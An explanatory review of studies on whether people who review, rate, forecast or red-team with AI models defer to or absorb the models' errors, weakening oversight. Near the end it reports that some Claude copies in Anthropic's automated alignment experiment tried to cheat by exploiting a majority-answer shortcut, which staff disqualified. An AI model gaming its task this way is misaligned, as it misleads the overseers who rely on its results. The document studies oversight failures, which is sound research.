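In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In their experiments, AI advice made people's answers more accurate but also more alike, and it reduced their unique knowledge. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people using AI were far less effective than groups without it. This resembles the case of the two red-teamers, whose estimates improved on average but no longer balanced each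 other out.

It is less clear whether people lose their unique knowledge or just stop using it. Purdue University's *Complementing work with AI* reports that Alok Gupta, one of the researchers, argues that relying on AI can erode this knowledge. But a group would lose just as much if everyone kept their knowledge and deferred to the advice instead of acting on it. To show erosion, researchers would need to take the advice away and see whether people start using their knowledge again.

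### A field test among forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for absorbed errors outside the laboratory, among people who forecast world events on the website Metaculus. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that already had an answer. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of judges.

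This figure probably overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. When an event is unpredictable, its outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have done better. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

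Spiro then tested whether forecasters had moved towards the models after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. For 179 questions that were open at the time, the test compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd did tend to move in the models' direction (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But as news comes in, good forecasters move towards the truth, and so may end up closer to any model that is often right. Spiro therefore separated the two influences:

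crowd's shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − crowd's earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − crowd's earlier forecast)

Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth and β₂ measures any further movement towards the models. The estimate for β₂ was 0.023, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36). This estimate means that if the models' forecast was ten points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by about a quarter of a point beyond what the truth explained.

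The test could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,300 questions, if the standard error shrinks in the usual way as questions are added. That is more than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests would be enough for a proper test.

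Spiro also collected the models' forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in early 2023, so the forecasters could not have used them. These models may have been trained on some of the outcomes, and Spiro flagged 27% of the 568 questions as likely cases. If a model was trained on the outcome, its forecast is likely to be close to the truth, which makes it harder to tell whether the crowd moved toward the model's forecast or toward the truth.

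Nobody recorded which forecasters consulted a model, and many may not have tried one two months after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecast is a median, so it may not move if only a few people copy a model. Even if it had clearly shifted, forecasters could have been deferring to ChatGPT rather than absorbing its errors, because they could have had it open while predicting.

These forecasters had good reason to ignore a model anyway, because the crowd was more accurate than the best model. The crowd's Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast, was 0.084, and the best model's was 0.161. Overseers, by contrast, increasingly work with models that are more accurate than they are.

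Finally, Spiro compared people's and models' errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" most in the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. If people had been absorbing the models' errors, the correlation should have risen.

But each correlation is based on just five subjects, and the later one on about 60 questions, including six about health. The questions also differed between the two periods. A permutation test, which checks how often random reshuffling would produce such a change, showed that the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The fall is therefore weak evidence that people moved away from the models.

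The earlier correlation of 0.87 is also uncertain (p = 0.053), but Spiro uses it to argue that if models learned these biases from people's writing, a forecaster who consults one may get an answer that supports her own mistake, when a human colleague might have challenged it. Her judgement wouldn't change, so a study of convergence would find no effect, but the shared error would last longer than it otherwise would.

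### How the laboratory and field results fit together

The laboratory experiments are better evidence on whether people can come to share a model's errors, because they assigned participants to groups at random, and Vicente and Matute tested participants without the AI. Spiro's result doesn't contradict these experiments, since it is too imprecise to rule out a real effect and concerns people who were better forecasters than the models.

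The effect sizes are also compatible. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiments, people moved about 8% of the way towards the biased algorithm's average error after 30 trials, and about 20% with longer use. If a quarter of Metaculus forecasters had been affected that strongly, the crowd's average would have moved 2% to 5% of the way towards the models. Spiro's confidence interval includes shifts of up to 7%. A 20% shift by every forecaster would be hard to reconcile with that interval, but was unlikely so soon after ChatGPT's launch.

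It is less clear how far the laboratory results apply to overseers. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about one kind of sample every time, which made its error easy to learn. A coding assistant that only occasionally leaves out ownership checks would give a reviewer a less consistent pattern to learn. A professional reviewer also knows why the check matters, whereas the participants had only a rule about an invented disease. Both differences should make her less likely to pick up the assistant's error, and studies of working reviewers are a better guide to how much experience protects against this.

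On the other hand, participants absorbed the error from an obviously fallible AI in a few minutes, on a task they could do almost perfectly alone. Reviewers spend months with assistants whose mistakes are much harder to see. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, the bias kept growing over a few hundred trials, and nobody has followed it long enough to see where it levels off.

Feedback could matter as much as expertise. Metaculus forecasters eventually find out what happened, so they can see when a bad habit picked up from a model makes their forecasts less accurate. Vicente and Matute's participants don't seem to have had any feedback after the practice round. Many overseers also get little feedback. For example, a reviewer who overlooks a missing ownership check may hear about it only if a customer finds someone else's invoice. Researchers could measure how quickly feedback can undo what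 people absorbed by repeating the experiment with a harder task and telling half the participants the right answer after each unaided sample.

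## What happens to reviewers and raters who work with models

Reviewers and raters have reason to doubt the model they work with, unlike the laboratory volunteers who picked up an AI's errors, who had no particular reason to doubt it. Several research teams have had people check work with a language model's help and counted the errors those people missed. None of these teams tested whether people kept making the same errors once the model was gone, so the results are much better evidence on whether people defer to a model than on whether they come to share its errors.

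### Code reviewers who start from a model's comments

A reviewer who reads a model's comments before she reads the code might find more flaws, or might check only the places the comments mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers with professional experience. The researchers planted 48 flaws, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in 12 small programs. The developers wrote 24 reviews from scratch and 24 starting from ChatGPT's review, which they could edit, extend or ignore. They wrote 24 more starting from a review that listed every planted flaw, which the researchers had prepared but presented as a model's work.

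Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews kept an average of 89% of the problems it reported. They identified a median of 50% of the planted flaws, the same as when they started from scratch. ChatGPT's reviews already identified 42% of the flaws on average, so the developers added few. They reported more problems overall than when they started from scratch (11.8 per review against 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. One serious flaw that ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

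If developers had searched the code independently of ChatGPT, and the flaws it missed were no harder for people to find than the others, they should have found about half of the 58% it missed, bringing the total to roughly 71%. The actual total was lower, so either developers stopped searching beyond ChatGPT's comments or the flaws it missed were hard for people too.

There is some evidence that starting from ChatGPT's review narrowed developers' attention. Between them, developers who did so commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the total was lower because reviewers of the same program more often commented on the same lines.

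*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites this experiment as showing that giving reviewers an AI review to start from is counterproductive. That is too strong, since the developers found as many planted flaws with the AI review as without it. The experiment was also too small to settle the question. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted flaw is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

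Laziness doesn't seem to be the cause. Developers who started from an AI review, even the complete one, took about as long as those who started from scratch, because they still had to understand and check each comment. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes while they reviewed four code changes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as a language model's work. Developers examined those parts as thoroughly as the rest and spent longer on them. Reviewers may therefore carefully check what a tool draws their attention to and still miss what it leaves out.

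A reviewer can easily fail to mention a missing ownership check, because there is no faulty line to comment on. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis adds, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, that a reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake because the two think differently, whereas a model writes code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. He bases this on how language models work and on general findings in psychology, and does not test it on reviewers.

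### Programmers who are confident in insecure code

Programmers also check their own work, and an assistant could make them worse at it. Ghanem argues that independence erodes, citing an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In the experiment, 47 people, mostly students, worked on five security tasks, 33 of them with an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model. People with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks, but were more confident in their code.

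Other studies have not clearly repeated this result. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which Codex users made at most 10% more critical security errors, and another in which GitHub's Copilot improved security on a complex problem. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers did one task with Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to have a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission.

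On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But nobody's code was fully secure on either task. In the connection task, all 44 developers failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the server. Only four acknowledged that their connection code was insecure, and three of those four had worked without Copilot.

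The developers seem to have already been prone to the same error as Copilot. Copilot left out the name check, but so did every developer who worked without it. Some of those developers used Copilot in their daily work and could have learned the omission there, but everyone left out the check, however often they used Copilot.

Copilot could also have caught some of these errors. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked it to improve the security of the developers' code, it added the missing name check in 42% of cases and recommended it in almost half of the rest. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot. A joint error can therefore occur because nobody asks the model to check for a flaw it is able to detect.

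### Checking a model that knows more than the checker

Scalable oversight research studies how people, or AI systems they trust, can reliably check the work of more capable AI systems. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. The result seemed encouraging, but in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest that, on questions of factual knowledge, people may simply have answered the ones they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

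Suppose a rater faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. She knows 40 and guesses the others, so alone she gets about 70 right. The model gets 75 right, and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 85 right. She has caught ten of the model's 25 errors without evaluating any of its arguments. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, the same strategy catches none of the model's errors.

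On the factual questions that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because easy questions also need less discussion.

The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 online workers discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but workers who used it were right only 69% of the time. Workers who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

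The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave their final estimates. Half of them also had a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

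The freelancers got 74% of the questions right without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 got 75% right, so the freelancers would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. Even when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after doing their research.

Searching for evidence shouldn't, on average, make people more confident in a wrong answer if they weigh what they find correctly. Suppose a freelancer is 75% sure of the model's answer, and an online search turns up support for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. She should become 80% sure if she finds support and drop to 60% if she finds none. When the answer is wrong, her confidence after the search should average 72%. But if she stays at 75% whenever she finds no support, it will average 78%.

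The freelancers' explanations suggest that many made this kind of mistake. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and they often became more confident when they found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that, with nothing disputing the answer, the only possible conclusion was "that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Correlation neglect may also have contributed, since GPT-4 had probably learned from many of the same kinds of web pages that the freelancers searched.

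The research was of some use, because the freelancers moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They were also mostly judging subjects they had no expertise in. A professional reviewer knows far more about her own field, but as models improve, she will more often have to check work she couldn't have produced herself.

### Raters who see a model's suggested labels

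Developers often measure models against raters' judgements, so raters who defer to a model can distort the measurement as well as the judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied this with 410 online workers. Most of them labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Five workers read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

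Among workers who saw no suggestions, the majority applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers could see GPT-4's labels, that figure rose to 81% to 87%, depending on how the researchers displayed them. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. They also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appeared four times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

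Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 against unaided workers' labels to 0.79 against those of workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

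The following example shows how this inflates a model's accuracy. A model labels 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe and is right about 800. A rater working alone is right about 900, and her errors are unrelated to the model's. Both are right about 720 answers and both are wrong about 20, so they agree on 740. A developer who treats her labels as the truth will conclude that the model is 74% accurate. With two possible labels, the general formula is:

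measured accuracy = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 × joint-error rate

As before, p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the model and the person checking it. When both make an error on the same item, the developer counts the model's answer as correct, which raises the measured accuracy.

Suppose the rater sees the model's labels and accepts them in half of the 260 cases where she would have disagreed. She and the model now agree on 870 answers, so the model appears to be 87% accurate. Her error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, and she catches 90 of the model's 200 errors, down from 180.

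The same labels can make a better model look worse. Suppose the developer also tests a new model that is 90% accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the rater and the old model.

| Source of the labels | Old model's measured accuracy (really 80%) | New model's measured accuracy (really 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater working alone | 74% | 82% |
| Rater who sees the old model's labels | 87% | 78% |

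With the second set of labels, the developer would keep the worse model. The distortion would usually be smaller in practice, because real models share many errors. If the rater had only deferred to the old model, the developer could correct the ranking by hiding that model's labels and asking her to label again. This wouldn't work if she had come to share the old model's errors, because her new labels would still favour it.

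The workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study labelled themes on which people often disagree. Some of the suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked, so part of the rise in GPT-4's score may have been deserved. The researchers also note that specialists might be less easily swayed. But the labels moved towards whichever model's suggestions the workers were shown, which is hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced them.

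### Raters who hand the work to a model

Some raters may paste the whole task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to write summaries.

More recent figures depend heavily on where researchers recruit. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. They detected no AI use in another Prolific group that they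 had asked not to use it.

These figures come from surveys with written answers, and there seems to be no equivalent figure for people who rate models. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in ratings, since someone who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better can click on its choice without pasting any text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed at least some workers using language models, though this doesn't show how many workers do so. Fifty-eight had used online workers to evaluate models' outputs.

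Anecdotal evidence suggests that some contractors who rate and improve OpenAI's models use AI to do the work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that one contractor saw people use it "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Cox also obtained internal rules that ban the practice. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

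Even honest, capable raters can't make up for this if enough of their colleagues submit a model's judgements instead of their own. In the example above, the old model's measured accuracy would rise from 74% to 76% if 8% of the labels were its own, and to about 96% if 84% were. It would rise without anyone's judgement changing, because the model would largely be scored against its own labels.

### Law students who caught most of an assistant's mistakes

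The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Courts can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The researchers trained 66 law students to check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the plaintiff had sued in time. Each student then had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Some worked alone, and others had an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that gave a verdict on each requirement and linked it to quotations from the case files.

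Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88.4% of the time alone and 93.7% with the assistant, while the assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time. Students also worked about a quarter faster with the assistant. Students using the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the advantage statistically significant.

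The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They accepted a wrong verdict on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly in only a few cases. But their own mistakes nearly cancelled out the benefit of their corrections. The assistant was wrong in 7.3% of judgements, so if the students corrected more than half of its errors, the uncorrected ones made up less than 3.7% of judgements. The students were wrong in 6.3% overall, so in at least 2.6% they must have gone wrong where the assistant was right.

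The most important result for oversight is how many defective cases the students found. In 18 evaluations, the plaintiff had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, or made a similar error. Students with the assistant caught 94% of these, compared with 61% for those without it. With faulty debtor addresses, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 and those without it caught 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

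The existing human review was weak. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to block judgment, but the court had granted all 92. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case on average. A reviewer with so little time could adopt some of a model's errors and still catch more defects with the model than without it.

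The design of the task probably explains much of the contrast with the other experiments. The students could check a quotation in seconds, whereas Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had to research unfamiliar subjects for 20 minutes. The students also had to decide on every requirement, whether or not the assistant had flagged it, while Tufano and colleagues' developers had to decide for themselves where to look. A checklist that included ownership checks would make a code reviewer consider them even if the model hadn't mentioned them, but it wouldn't help with a kind of flaw that nobody had listed.

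### Whether any of this is convergence

Schroeder and colleagues' workers showed the clearest deference, adopting labels shown on their screens. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers also deferred, but their own research then strengthened their belief in the wrong answers. People might well hold a belief longer if they think they have verified it than if they have merely accepted it, but the experiment didn't test this. Worledge and colleagues' students deferred more selectively, which improved the review.

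Tufano and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence of narrowed attention. A developer whose attention narrows may still recognise a flaw if she looks at the right line, so her judgement need not have changed. But if, once the model's comments are gone, she still searches only for the kinds of problem it used to report, she has developed a blind spot like the model's, even if she never accepted a wrong answer from it.

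None of the experiments shows convergence. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) comes closest to showing a lasting change in habits. This interview study covers three groups of software engineers: those who learned their trade before AI tools, those who adopted them mid-career and those who have always used them. It describes a shift from preventing security problems to reacting to them. But interviews don't reveal which flaws people miss, and the engineers who have always used AI also have the shortest careers.

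*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written code affects reviewers' automation bias, fatigue, confidence and skill, especially among junior staff.

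## What happens to red-teamers and researchers who work with models

A reviewer judges work that someone hands her, so if she misses a flaw, the code and her verdict stay on file and a colleague can find the mistake later. Red-teamers and researchers choose what to look at. If a red-teamer testing the invoice program never thinks to request another customer's bill, her report contains no wrong verdict for a colleague to find. It lists only the tests she ran, which may all be sound.

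This makes a shared blind spot harder to measure than in review. The joint-error formula requires cases that both the person and the model have judged, and tests that nobody wrote provide none. A more useful measure is coverage, the share of possible kinds of failure that a person or team examines.

### How much a team leaves untested

Suppose a shop's chatbot can fail in eight ways, and each of three testers examines four of them.

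| Kind of failure | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Invents a refund policy | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Gives unsafe advice about a product | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Insults a customer | ✓ | – | – |
| Makes a payment without permission | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Quotes the wrong price | – | ✓ | – |
| Treats some customers unfairly | – | – | ✓ |
| Hides its own mistake | – | – | – |

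If three testers each cover half of a list of eight kinds of failure, and their choices are unrelated, the team misses one kind in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). If all three ask the same model for ideas and end up testing the same four kinds, they miss 50%, though each has done as much work as before.

A model can also help each tester cover more. Suppose it suggests 40% of the possible kinds of failure, all three testers examine those, and each also examines some of the other 60% on her own initiative. If each covers half of that remainder, she covers 70% in total and the team misses only 7.5%. If each relies on the model and covers only a quarter of the remainder, she still covers 55%, more than she did without the model, but the team now misses about 25%. To do as well as they did without the model, the testers must each cover about 41% of the remainder.

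In practice, the unaided team would probably do worse than this, because testers who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. The example also counts every kind of failure equally, whereas a team might sensibly test the most dangerous one three times. But de Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI help narrows ideas most when people work under constraints, as red-teamers do, so it seems likely to make their ideas overlap somewhat more.

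Counting the failures a red team finds won't reveal that overlap. Suppose people alone find 12 kinds of failure, a model alone finds 14, and people working with the model find 15. The third group has the highest count, but if it found the model's 14 plus one more, and the people working alone found seven that the model missed, then running the people and the model separately would have found 21. A fair test of AI help in red-teaming has to compare which failures each group finds. The studies below are about scientists and AI agents, so they apply to red teams only by inference.

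### Whether scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics

Scientists publish what they chose to study, so we can see whether a field's range of questions is shrinking. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI could lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They told Scientific American that this could happen in two ways. Researchers may drift towards questions that AI tools are good at answering, because those tools make them more productive. AI may also replace people who see a problem differently, leaving fewer chances for someone to notice a false assumption.

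In safety research, a model can help someone build an automatically scored test in an afternoon, but it can't do much to speed up a year-long study of how hospital staff respond to a chatbot's bad advice. A researcher who wants results quickly may be tempted to choose the test.

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They found about 311,000 papers that applied AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics.

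To measure this, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, drew random batches of papers and calculated:

knowledge extent = distance from the batch's average position to its most distant paper

The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but AI papers were also closer together on a second measure that uses the whole batch. AI work was concentrated where data were plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less, so some groups may be repeating each other's work without knowing it.

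The 4.63% figure describes only AI papers, which were 0.75% of the total. Most of those papers used older methods that analyse data but don't generate research questions. A biologist who asked ChatGPT what to study next and then ran an ordinary experiment would probably count as not using AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

AI can also widen a field. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had worked out. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on those proteins then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures, but found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold made neglected proteins easier to study, whereas the tools in Hao and colleagues' sample were most useful where data was already plentiful.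 A language model could widen or narrow safety research, depending on whether people use it to get into unfamiliar areas or to work faster in familiar ones.

### Using AI or studying it

A field's topics can also become more alike because its members study AI, whether or not they use it. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics for this reason. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both fields, and its results show that a raw trend can be misleading.

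Bekkerman and colleagues compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million, published between 2015 and 2025. In physics and mathematics, the average difference between papers hardly changed. In computer science it fell almost steadily from 2015, long before ChatGPT, and if anything the fall has slowed slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute the fall to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become more alike faster after 2022, but much of this came from standard statements about licences and authors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases made the trend much flatter.

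AI safety research is closer to computer science than to physics, and many of its researchers study the same few models. So their topics could converge even if none of them used a model to plan their work.

However, the average similarity between pairs of papers would barely change if scientists abandoned a small topic, because two papers picked at random already have little in common. A neglected safety problem may be such a topic. *More of the same?* (2026) instead looked for passages that closely resemble recent work and found them in a growing share of papers, with the largest increase coming as scientists took up language models for writing. Some of these passages expressed the same scientific idea, but they were not necessarily a paper's main contribution, so papers could share more background material and still address different questions.

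Grant proposals are better evidence about what researchers plan to study. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from two US agencies between 2021 and 2025. The study linked language model use to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. The article treats the models as the cause, but applicants who were short of ideas may have been the most likely to ask a model for help.

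Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found a trend in the opposite direction among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% more than expected from the earlier trend. Scientists from any one field also spread out more evenly across the others, instead of all moving into the same fashionable area, which could have narrowed science. Those whose papers looked most AI-written were already the most exploratory before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that language models caused this.

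Another of their results is less reassuring for oversight. Scientists who work across fields often have collaborators from those fields, but this link was weaker among heavier users of AI writing, and it weakened further after 2022. If a safety researcher moves into biology with a model's help instead of a biologist's, she broadens her research but has no biologist to tell her when the model is wrong.

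### Hypotheses that models seldom suggest

A model could offer a wide range of ideas and still leave out an important kind. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in recent preprints and asked the preprints' authors to rate them, and 6,749 scientists took part. Hypotheses from models without step-by-step reasoning tended to be similar, but those from reasoning models were as varied as the human authors' own.

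This weakens the case that models narrow research, because many of the experiments on homogenization used older models. But every model, reasoning or not, was far less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent.

Null hypotheses are important in safety research. Suppose a researcher asks a model for hypotheses about a new training method meant to make chatbots more honest. The model might suggest that the method works best in long conversations or on larger models, but it is less likely to suggest that the method makes no difference. If she is used to testing what the model proposes, she may never check for that possibility, and her company may keep relying on a safeguard that does nothing. Measuring how varied her hypotheses were would not reveal this omission.

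Asking a model to check a research plan for originality may not help either. Bao and colleagues found that models strongly favoured hypotheses from language models when rating novelty. The scientists preferred probable and familiar hypotheses to novel ones, so some of the narrowing may come from which of a model's suggestions people choose to pursue.

Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, a growing share of papers contained no null statements, and the literature became less spread out. The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but other things also changed in those years, and Bekkerman and colleagues found no such narrowing in physics or mathematics. Whether science as a whole has narrowed seems to depend on which papers researchers count and how they measure them.

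### A simulated research community

Simulations can isolate the effect of a shared AI, but they require strong assumptions. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated a community of 100 scientists. Each scientist has a list of 20 yes-or-no choices representing her methods, tools and beliefs. How well each choice works depends on five of the others. A scientist can therefore get stuck with a list that no single change would improve, even though a very different list would be much better.

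In each round, a scientist copies the most successful colleague she is in contact with, asks the AI, or changes one of her choices at random to see whether it helps. In one version of the simulation, asking the AI replaces some of the copying, much as a scientist might ask a chatbot to summarise the literature. In the other, it replaces some of her own experiments.

The shared AI suggests four of the 20 choices made by one of the community's top performers. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with a personalised AI, which tries all 16 combinations of those four choices and suggests the one that works best with the rest of each scientist's list. Scientists accept a suggestion only if it improves their results.

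The scientists' lists became alike faster with the shared AI than without AI, and the community settled on a poorer solution in the long run. The personalised AI did best when scientists asked it only occasionally. When they asked it often, that community also settled on a poorer solution, and a community in which only half the scientists had the AI outperformed all the others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the members with AI made large gains early, while the rest kept exploring and found later improvements that everyone could copy.

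This is a reason for a red team to have some members work without a model. But much of the harm in the simulation comes from the rule that asking the AI uses up a scientist's turn, even when the answer is useless. A real researcher can ask a model in a minute and spend the rest of the day on her own experiment. Frequent use of the personalised AI also helped in the simulation on problems where the choices depended more heavily on each other.

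The simulated scientists also always know whether a suggestion has improved their results, so none of them adopts a mistake. The simulation therefore shows how a shared source can narrow a search, but not how people come to miss the same errors. The shared AI only recycles what the community has already found, while a real language model has learned from far more than one research community's work.

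### Evidence from AI safety research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 acted as researchers. They looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people overseeing models more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

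Anthropic's staff had given each copy of the model a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, so that the copies wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. Without these starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as much as the human researchers. Some of the similarity may have come from the forum where the copies shared their findings, rather than from the copies being the same model.

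This supports both sides of the argument. The copies' narrowness hurt their results, but they could run experiments quickly and cheaply, and they still beat people by a wide margin. The advantage may not carry over to other problems. Anthropic chose this one because it has a single objective score, and a red team has no such score for how many kinds of failure it has yet to think of. The copies' best method also made no statistically significant difference when staff tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system.

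The fix took little effort, and a red team could copy it by giving each tester a different starting point. But in Anthropic's experiment, people chose the starting points. If a red team's manager asked a model to choose them, the list might contain eight versions of what the model would have suggested anyway.

Anthropic expects the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having ideas to judging whether the experiments are sound. Some copies tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. The staff saw that this shortcut defeated the purpose of the experiment and disqualified the result. Convergence would put this sort of judgement at risk.

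One safety researcher describes a meeting to plan an AI safety grant proposal that began with ten ideas from ChatGPT. The lead author told the group to work from those, and by the end of the day the document was almost the same as ChatGPT's list. The researcher thought the ideas were years out of date and had already been carried out by other teams, but the proposal won funding. Another writer worries that safety researchers who all consult the same few models will adopt the methods and interpretations those models tend to suggest, and will neglect whatever the models do badly.

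Neither account includes any measurements. The first comes from someone who opposes using language models for brainstorming, and the group it describes seems to have deferred to ChatGPT because the person in charge told them to. The second is closer to a prediction than an observation.

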